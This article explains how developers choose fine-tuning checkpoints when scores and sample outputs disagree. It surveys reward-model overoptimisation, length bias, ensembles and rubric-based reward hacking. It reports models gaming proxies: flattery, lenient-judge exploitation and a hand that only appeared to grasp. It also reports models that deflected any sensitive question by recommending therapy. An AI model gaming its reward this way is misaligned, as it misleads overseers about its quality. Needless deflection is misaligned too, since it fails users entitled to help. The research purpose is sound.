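# Judging a fine-tuned language model when its sample outputs and its scores disagree

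## What do researchers look at when they judge a checkpoint?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large general collection. Developers use it to adapt the model to a more specific purpose, such as following instructions or solving maths problems. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The training software saves a copy of the weights at intervals, and each copy is called a checkpoint. At the end of training, the developer has several checkpoints and normally keeps one.

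Researchers judge a checkpoint by scores that a program computes over many prompts, and by reading text the checkpoint writes. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes both as part of the company's review before a release. OpenAI runs evaluation datasets for maths, coding and chat, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model is. Its own experts also talk to the model in spot checks, informally called "vibe checks". The choice becomes difficult when the checkpoint with the better scores is not the one that writes the better text.

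### Where the checkpoints come from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written answers to example prompts. Each step raises the probability that the model gives to such answers, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied runs of 249, 252 or 756 steps. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every 25 steps and at the end, so each run left 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints to choose from. Across 75 runs, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst checkpoint of the same run was 3.5 percentage points.

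In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The training data therefore changes as the model changes, which helps make training unstable. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of at most about a billion parameters for 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints from each run. For one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last checkpoint solved 21.0% of the competition problems in the MATH-500 test on average. The checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out problems solved 21.5%, and the one with the highest training reward solved 19.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, the checkpoint with the highest training reward did better than the other two. With three runs per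 setting, these differences are too small to show which way of choosing a checkpoint is best.

Training ends when the budget runs out, so the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best. It is still a sensible default and is often hard to beat.

### Scores that need a known answer

Validation loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to reference answers held out from training:

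L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next reference token | prompt and the reference tokens before it)

Here N is the number of answer tokens in the held-out set. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave each of them 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11, so lower is better. Perplexity, which is also common, is the exponential of this loss and ranks checkpoints the same way. The model generates no text during the calculation. At every position it receives the reference answer so far, even where it would have chosen a different token. A checkpoint that would phrase a correct answer in its own words can have a worse loss than one that has learned the reference style.

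Automatic correctness checks score text that the model itself writes. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, or runs the model's code against tests. Chang and colleagues normalised each answer and then required an exact match. The result depends on format as well as knowledge. In the evaluation that Nguyen and colleagues used, an answer outside the required format counted as wrong. In *Lecture 12* of his course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert warns that a formatting mismatch can cut a model's score from 60% to almost nothing.

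A benchmark score summarizes a model's results on a fixed set of tasks, usually as a percentage. According to Lambert, developers base every training decision on benchmark scores, including which checkpoint to release.

### Scores that stand for a preference

Most writing has no answer key. For an apology letter or a summary, developers instead collect comparisons, in which people see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. They then train a reward model on these choices: a language model altered so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives the standard formula that links the numbers to the choices:

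P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives high probabilities to the answers people chose.

A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score would raise a logged mean reward from 2.9 to 102.9 without changing any of those predictions. The training comparisons also pair answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. A mean reward of 2.9 is therefore informative only when compared with another checkpoint's mean on the same prompts, using the same reward model.

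In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted each reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. For one post about a failing relationship, the human summary scored −1.66, the SFT model's summary −3.42 and the reinforcement learning model's summary 2.87. The reinforcement learning summary's lead of 4.53 over the human one corresponds to a predicted 99% chance that a person would prefer it. On held-out comparisons, however, the largest reward model agreed with the human choice 69% of the time. The mean score on the same validation data also differed between reward models, at 2.1 for the smallest, 0.9 for the middle one and 4.8 for the largest.

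A new checkpoint can also have a higher mean reward than the old one even when people would usually prefer the old one's answers. Suppose the new checkpoint gains 10 points on one prompt in five and loses 1.25 on each of the others. Its mean reward rises by exactly 1, but the formula predicts that people would prefer its answer only about 38% of the time, because extra reward barely raises the predicted preference once it is near certain.

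Win rate is the proportion of prompts on which a judge prefers one checkpoint's answer to another's, or to a fixed reference answer. The judge may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model instructed to compare two answers or score them. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions, under which the model judge must give a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or tie, and must ignore the order and length of the answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and it chose their best model's summaries over the human ones nearly 80% of the time.

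### How far the model has moved

Researchers who use reinforcement learning also watch a quantity that is not a measure of quality. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of its starting model. To estimate it, they let the trained model write answers, compute how probable each answer is under both models, and average the difference of the logarithms:

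KL(trained ‖ start) = average of [log p_trained(answer) − log p_start(answer)]

If the trained model writes a certain answer once in 100 attempts and the starting model would have written it once in 1,000, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3. Identical models have a KL divergence of zero. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so that the model gains by scoring well and pays for drifting:

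total reward = r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(trained ‖ start)

The coefficient β determines how much drift reduces the reward. Huang and colleagues used 0.05, so a divergence of 85 lowers the reward by 4.25 points. Two of their smallest models reached divergences of roughly 50 and 85 but still had a higher total reward than the other runs. GPT-3.5 rated these models' summaries above the human ones less than 20% of the time, and when the researchers read the output, they found whole sentences with no spaces between the words.

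A very large KL divergence is a reason to look for a fault, but a moderate one is little evidence of either good or bad quality. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a healthy run with β, the weight on the KL penalty, set to zero. The divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs. Lambert reports that practitioners now use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models and agents, no KL term at all. Without that term, nothing in the reward itself keeps the model near its starting point.

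### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical effects. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how even the draw is. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one different word near the beginning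 can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

Greedy decoding can mislead anyone who compares two checkpoints by eye, because it can make a tiny change look complete. If the probability of opening with an apology rises from 49% to 51%, and the only alternative is a direct reply, the output goes from never opening with an apology to always doing so. Sampling once from each checkpoint can suggest a change where there is none, since even two identical checkpoints would often produce different answers. Several samples per prompt from each checkpoint give a fairer picture.

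Scores vary for the same reason. Lambert reports repeated runs of the same evaluations on 14 models during the development of Olmo 3, an open language model. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 on the MATH benchmark. Greedy decoding would remove most of that variation, but reasoning models score best with some randomness, and Qwen's developers tell users not to use it.

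### Reading, counting and taste

Reading samples is usually called qualitative evidence, and scores are called quantitative. These terms describe whether the evidence is a description or a number, and they are a poor guide to how objective it is. For example, someone who reads 50 answers and finds an invented citation in 14 of them has produced a number that a colleague can check by reading the same answers.

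A score with two decimal places may rest on subjective preferences. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that people's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed and cover several qualities at once, which the reward model must combine into one number. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs examined a reward model trained on public preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that it strongly marked down web addresses. A reader of the post then searched the data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address, and 199 in which only the chosen one did. The labellers may have had good reasons, such as links that led nowhere. But a developer who wants an assistant to cite its sources would still inherit the penalty on links, and would not be able to tell from the score.

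### Four patterns of conflict

Disagreements between scores and samples fall into four patterns, which call for different explanations. The examples are invented.

The score may rise while the samples get worse. For example, a company trains a customer-service assistant, and between step 400 and step 800 the mean reward on a fixed set of prompts climbs from 1.1 to 2.9. At step 400 the assistant tells customers how to get a refund, but by step 800 it thanks them for their patience and praises the question before reaching the refund in the third paragraph. One possible cause is overoptimisation, which Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes as training that keeps improving a proxy after true quality has begun to fall. OpenAI likewise reported that automatic evaluations of its April 2025 GPT-4o update looked good while some expert testers felt that something was off (quoted in Willison, 2025).

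A score can also stay the same when the outputs visibly change. For example, two checkpoints of a model that answers questions about contracts might each get 71 out of 100 right, though one replies in a single clipped sentence and the other quotes the clause and explains it. The score measures only correctness, so it may be accurate even if a reader is right that the outputs differ. The two checkpoints may also get different questions right. Each got 29 wrong, and if they missed none of the same questions, they differ in correctness on 58 of the 100.

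Samples sometimes look better while correctness stays about the same. For example, a maths-tutoring model begins to set out its work in numbered steps with a confident closing line, and everyone who reads the samples prefers the new checkpoint. But it gets 61% of 300 test problems right, compared with 62% before. The readers may have mistaken good layout for good reasoning. Or the checking program may fail to recognise answers in the new layout, in which case the model has improved but its score hasn't risen.

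Checkpoints are hardest to judge when two scores disagree and reading the outputs doesn't show which checkpoint is better. For example, a model that drafts replies to patients has its lowest validation loss at step 300, but a model judge prefers the replies from step 500 on 56% of prompts. A nurse reads 20 pairs without knowing which checkpoint wrote which reply. She prefers step 300 in nine, step 500 in eight, and calls three a tie, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either checkpoint. The two scores can both be accurate and still favor different checkpoints, because validation loss measures how well the model predicts replies that someone else wrote, while the judge compares replies that the model wrote itself.

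## Why can the reward score rise while the answers get worse?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. Every reward model overrates some answers, and these can make up a growing share of what the trained model writes. The reward score then keeps rising even as people find the answers worse. Researchers have measured this overoptimisation with human raters, with large reward models in place of people, and recently with panels of model judges.

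### How training exploits an error

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between answers from earlier versions of the language model. If people comparing a customer-service assistant's answers usually chose the politer one, the reward model learns to give extra points for thanks and apologies. Those points are a reasonable guide to what people want as long as the assistant's answers range from curt to courteous.

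Early in training, the highest-scoring answers are mostly better ones, which explain the refund clearly and politely. Once nearly every answer explains the refund, the remaining differences in score come largely from politeness, so further training adds more thanks. Before long the answers contain more thanks than any answer in the original comparisons, so the reward model has no data on answers like these. The score keeps rising as thanks are added, even though the refund instructions have slipped to the third paragraph.

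Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. A held-out test can reveal overfitting, but it would miss the problem here because the assistant also thanks customers too much on new prompts, and the same reward model overrates the thanks there too. The reward score can therefore rise even on prompts that training never used. To detect the problem, a developer needs a separate source of judgement, such as people or a reward model not used in training. Some papers use "overfitting" for both problems.

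### Measuring the rise and fall with a gold model

Tracking the decline with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way.

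They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy's favourite is the one that counts. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of answers, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. Its KL divergence from the original model follows from n alone:

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

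For n = 16 this gives about 1.8, and for n = 1,000 about 5.9.

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the original model's score to zero. They found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at the start, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain as the model moves away. The reinforcement learning formula reaches its maximum where log d = a/b − 1. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, that is log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5:

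| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The proxy score has no such peak. At high divergences it grew roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted it well. If the growth were exactly proportional, the proxy score would rise by 78% between d = 4.5 and d = 8, while the gold score fell by a quarter. A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. At d = 12.2 the gold score would have lost all its improvement, and the proxy score would still be rising.

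Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held in a later experiment with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

For quality to fall while the score rises, the proxy's errors must grow as the answers move outside the range of the comparisons, which happened with the thanks. Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in quality. Half of the apparent gain is false, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues think the growing errors are the main reason for the b term. Larger proxies had smaller values of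 b, so they could be optimised further before quality fell.

A larger language model did not overoptimise any sooner. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but it affected a and b less regularly than proxy size did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers had usually taken the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its preference data could support.

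In these experiments, the penalty on KL divergence, which many developers use as a safeguard, made runs stop diverging sooner but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so a divergence of 20 can be harmless with reinforcement learning and far past the peak gold score with best-of-n.

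Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured win rates for such methods with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Answers can therefore still get worse with further optimization when there is no separate reward model, because the preference data is a limited sample of what people want and the language model can move beyond what that sample covers.

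### What a gold model cannot show about people

These simulations define quality as whatever the gold model rewards. Suppose labellers tend to choose confident answers without checking them, and a gold model trained on their choices rewards confidence. A checkpoint that became more confident and less accurate could then appear to improve on both curves. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

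A gold model also gives the same pair of answers the same verdict every time, whereas people disagree with one another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) imitated this disagreement by reversing 25% of the labels in some experiments. Random reversals add noise, but they don't reproduce a lasting disagreement, such as one between customers who want a short answer and customers who want an explanation.

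The simulation may also make proxies look better than they are. The gold model and the proxy are both reward models built on similar language models, and Gao and colleagues note that the two models' errors may be correlated. If both overrate strange text, the gold score stays high even though a human reader would rate the text much lower. The curves are good evidence that a proxy can stop tracking the judge it learned from, but they don't show at what KL divergence human readers will start to object.

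### What human raters found

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people rate overoptimised models two years before Gao's simulations. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some models moved much further from the SFT model than others. Labellers compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' choices.

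Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimised a summarisation model by training it too far against an early reward model. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a work password and a secretive girlfriend followed nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, row of question marks and closing plea for help. Anyone who read three of them would have seen the fault. When the researchers used the final reward model and trained moderately, labellers preferred their largest model's summaries to the human ones.

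Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a cheaper check. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher scores. The comparison can expose a quirk that one reward model learned from its half of the data, because that quirk may be absent from the other half. It can't expose a bias that both halves share, for example because the same labellers liked long answers, so Bai and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive. Close agreement between the two scores is therefore only weak reassurance,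 although a growing gap is a clear warning.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare checkpoints from their final training run. The reward model had greatly overestimated how strongly people would prefer the later checkpoints, even though it scored answers to held-out prompts. People still preferred the trained checkpoints to the starting model by a wide margin, so the reward score exaggerated a real improvement. Part of the exaggeration came from the held-out prompts, where each checkpoint wrote only the last answer in a conversation that other models had written. The crowdworkers held whole conversations with the checkpoints, and when Bai and colleagues scored those instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A gap between reward scores and human preferences therefore doesn't by itself show that quality has fallen.

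Earlier in the project, the quality of the answers had fallen noticeably. Many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the reward for harmlessness. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and scores well on hostile prompts, and the models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness could still improve. The researchers partly corrected the problem by training on a larger proportion of ordinary requests for help.

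### Length and confident tone

Length is the most thoroughly measured exploitable feature. Longer answers often contain more information, so people have some reason to choose them, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the reward gained in training came from length. It sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward within each band before and after reinforcement learning. If the answers had improved in other ways, the reward should have risen among answers of similar length.

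On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training. Only 2% of the total rise in reward came from gains among answers in the same length band. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty. The share was 27% on a set of general conversations and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

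Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model. Training for length must have changed something besides length, because the resulting WebGPT answers averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. The raters were language models, which may also have a length bias.

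Removing the reward model's reliance on length proved difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, because it had relied mostly on length for that dataset. Length mattered less in Stiennon's summarisation work. The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did, but after the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

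There is less evidence on confident tone. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of answers where the better one was known, and found three pairs where the model strongly favoured the worse answer. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was fluent, detailed and misleading. The worst case concerned US presidential elections. One answer apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College in a helpful tone but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win out of 538. Three pairs can't show how often this happens, and researchers had written the misleading answer by hand, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Still, a reward model that can't check facts has little except style to base its score on when it compares a confident error with an honest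 admission of ignorance.

The direction of such errors is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues remark that crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. But the reward model that Riggs examined, also trained on preference data from Anthropic, gave links lower scores.

### Combining several reward models

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, a group of them should be harder to exploit than one. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

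Suppose four of the models give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, so under averaging this answer beats a rival that all five models score at 2.5. Ranking by the lowest score puts the rival ahead, 2.5 to 2. The penalised score subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is 4 for the first answer and 0 for the rival. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first answer gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the rival keeps its 2.5. Averaging lets a single faulty model determine the outcome, and the two more cautious rules prevent that.

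In best-of-n sampling with 25% of labels reversed, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

However, Coste and colleagues measured success with a simulated gold model, and an ensemble can only correct errors on which its members disagree. If the preference data favours long answers, five reward models trained on it will probably all favour them too. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found several kinds of exploitation that persisted because every member of the ensemble made a similar mistake. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs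 than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but even the better ensembles did not eliminate the problem.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the trained model's current answers, train a new reward model on them and continue training. The new comparisons cover the answers that were missing from the old reward model's training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao's formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b × d × log k to the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, one round of distance 8 gives a gold score of 1.35, while two rounds of distance 4 give 3.56.

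Bai and colleagues found evidence from human raters that the method helps. They updated their models roughly every week and used the new versions to collect more comparisons. They then trained two models on datasets of equal size, one with only the original comparisons and one with a mix of old and new. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of RLHF with a simulated gold model and a small, 410-million-parameter language model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every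 version they tried.

Gao's prediction assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped and that the gains add up. Continuing this way was the least reliable method in Wolf's experiments. Models that started from the previous round's final weights did not recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the SFT model, with the improved reward model, was the safest method. The models were small and every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, so a developer who stopped each round early might get better results. But an overtrained checkpoint appears to be a poor starting point for further training, even with an improved reward model.

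### Rubrics and automatic checks

Many developers now replace the single reward score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge can still be too lenient, even though a rubric looks more objective than a general preference. For example, if a criterion requires an answer about a painkiller to give both the usual dose and the daily maximum, the judge might accept an answer that gives only the usual dose.

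*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models regraded the answers using the same rubrics. With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, from 39% to 65%. The judge's most common error was the one in the painkiller example, crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.

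An outside medical benchmark, HealthBench, confirmed the decline. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by its reward would have kept one of the last and worst affected. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training, and the rate of rejected credits was lower and did not grow.

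Using a stronger judge in training did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Model judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they compared the answers without one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All these verdicts come from language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat the panel as ground truth, although it agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other.

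They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to identify when a model starts to exploit them. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly leave out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training.

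Answer keys and software tests leave less room for a judge's mistakes, but they are proxies too. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to faulty reasoning that reaches the right number, and code can pass every test but fail on an input that no test covers. Stiennon and colleagues found early on that a fixed formula doesn't prevent overoptimisation. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a learned reward model. ROUGE is much cruder than a correctness check, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly training would exploit an answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues report that in some experiments with automatically checked tasks, models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious. They conclude that a rising reward on such tasks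 need not mean that the model has become more capable.

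## How well do validation loss and held-out scores pick a checkpoint?

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward score, so developers often track validation loss, which takes little compute. But in several studies, the loss reached its lowest point early in training, and later checkpoints produced better answers. Scoring generated answers to held-out prompts avoids the mistake of choosing that early checkpoint. Researchers have found it much harder to show that these scores pick a better checkpoint than the final one.

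### Why loss and generated answers can disagree

Suppose a reference answer is ten tokens long. Checkpoint A gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 at six positions. At the other four it gives the correct token 0.45 and a rival token 0.5. Checkpoint B gives the correct token 0.95 at nine positions and only 0.001 at the tenth. Validation loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

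loss of A = (6 × 0.511 + 4 × 0.799) / 10 = 0.63

loss of B = (9 × 0.051 + 1 × 6.908) / 10 = 0.74

A has the lower loss, but greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each position, gets six tokens right with A and nine with B. One token accounts for 94% of B's loss. If B had given that token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, its loss would have been 0.51, lower than A's, and its greedy choices would have been the same.

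The loss still accurately measures how probable the reference text is. At a temperature of 1, A would write all ten tokens of the reference about once in 520 attempts, and B about once in 1,590. But few developers need their model to reproduce a reference word for word. The count of correct tokens doesn't show which checkpoint is better either. If B's one mistake is the digit that gives the final result, its answer is wrong. A model also has to continue from its own mistakes when it writes freely, but not when it is scored for loss.

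Repeated training on the same examples can widen the disagreement, because the model becomes more confident in both its right and wrong predictions. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss at that position by about 0.1, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 2.3. The average loss can therefore rise even when greedy decoding would produce the same text.

Loss also gives every token the same weight. In a 200-token solution to a maths problem, the final number might be two tokens long and so get 1% of the weight.

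### Training past the lowest loss

This disagreement appeared in early work on instruction-following models. When training OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) continued supervised fine-tuning past the point of lowest validation loss and chose a checkpoint by a reward model's score. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that held-out perplexity rose while the generated answers kept improving, so they chose checkpoints using a small development set.

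*Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for every epoch, or pass through the training data, of one such run. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 15 epochs on 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. A model judge compared each checkpoint's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 100 held-out prompts, with a correction for length. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate, from epoch 11. They also scored all 15 checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of 805 prompts.

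| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, 100 held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

The lowest loss came at epoch 2. Stopping there would have kept a checkpoint with an AlpacaEval win rate of 16.5%, compared with 29.77% at epoch 11, when the loss was nearly twice as high. The generated answers were clearly the better guide here. Judging them was also practical, since judging all 15 checkpoints on 100 prompts took slightly less than twice as many judge calls as scoring one checkpoint on AlpacaEval.

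The last checkpoint scored higher on AlpacaEval than the epoch 11 checkpoint, although its held-out win rate was 8.7 points lower. From epoch 7 onwards, the held-out win rate ranged from 38.5% to 52.8%, while the AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 28.1% and 30.8%. With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so much of epoch 11's lead was probably luck. The two sets of prompts also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference. These results come from a single run, and a language model made all the judgements.

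The same pattern appeared in models trained to use a search tool. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye et al., 2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model learned from a much larger model's complete demonstrations on 1,000 questions, with one to four demonstrations per question, and training lasted three, five or seven epochs. The researchers measured loss on demonstrations for 818 held-out questions and success on 3,000 others, where the model ran its own searches.

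Eleven of these runs had loss records. In 10 of them the first epoch's checkpoint had the lowest loss, but in all 11 the checkpoint with the highest success rate came from epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have given a success rate 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below the best checkpoint's, with a median gap of 3.9. In a seven-epoch run with one demonstration per question, the success rate rose from 45.4% after the first epoch to 52.1% after the sixth.

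The last checkpoint was a strong choice in these runs too. It was the best or tied for best in six of the twelve combinations of demonstrations and epochs, and it was never more than 1.2 points behind in the others. Each success rate had a 95% confidence interval of nearly 2 points either way, so the tests could not separate most of the late checkpoints. Ye and colleagues call reliable selection on a small evaluation budget an open question.

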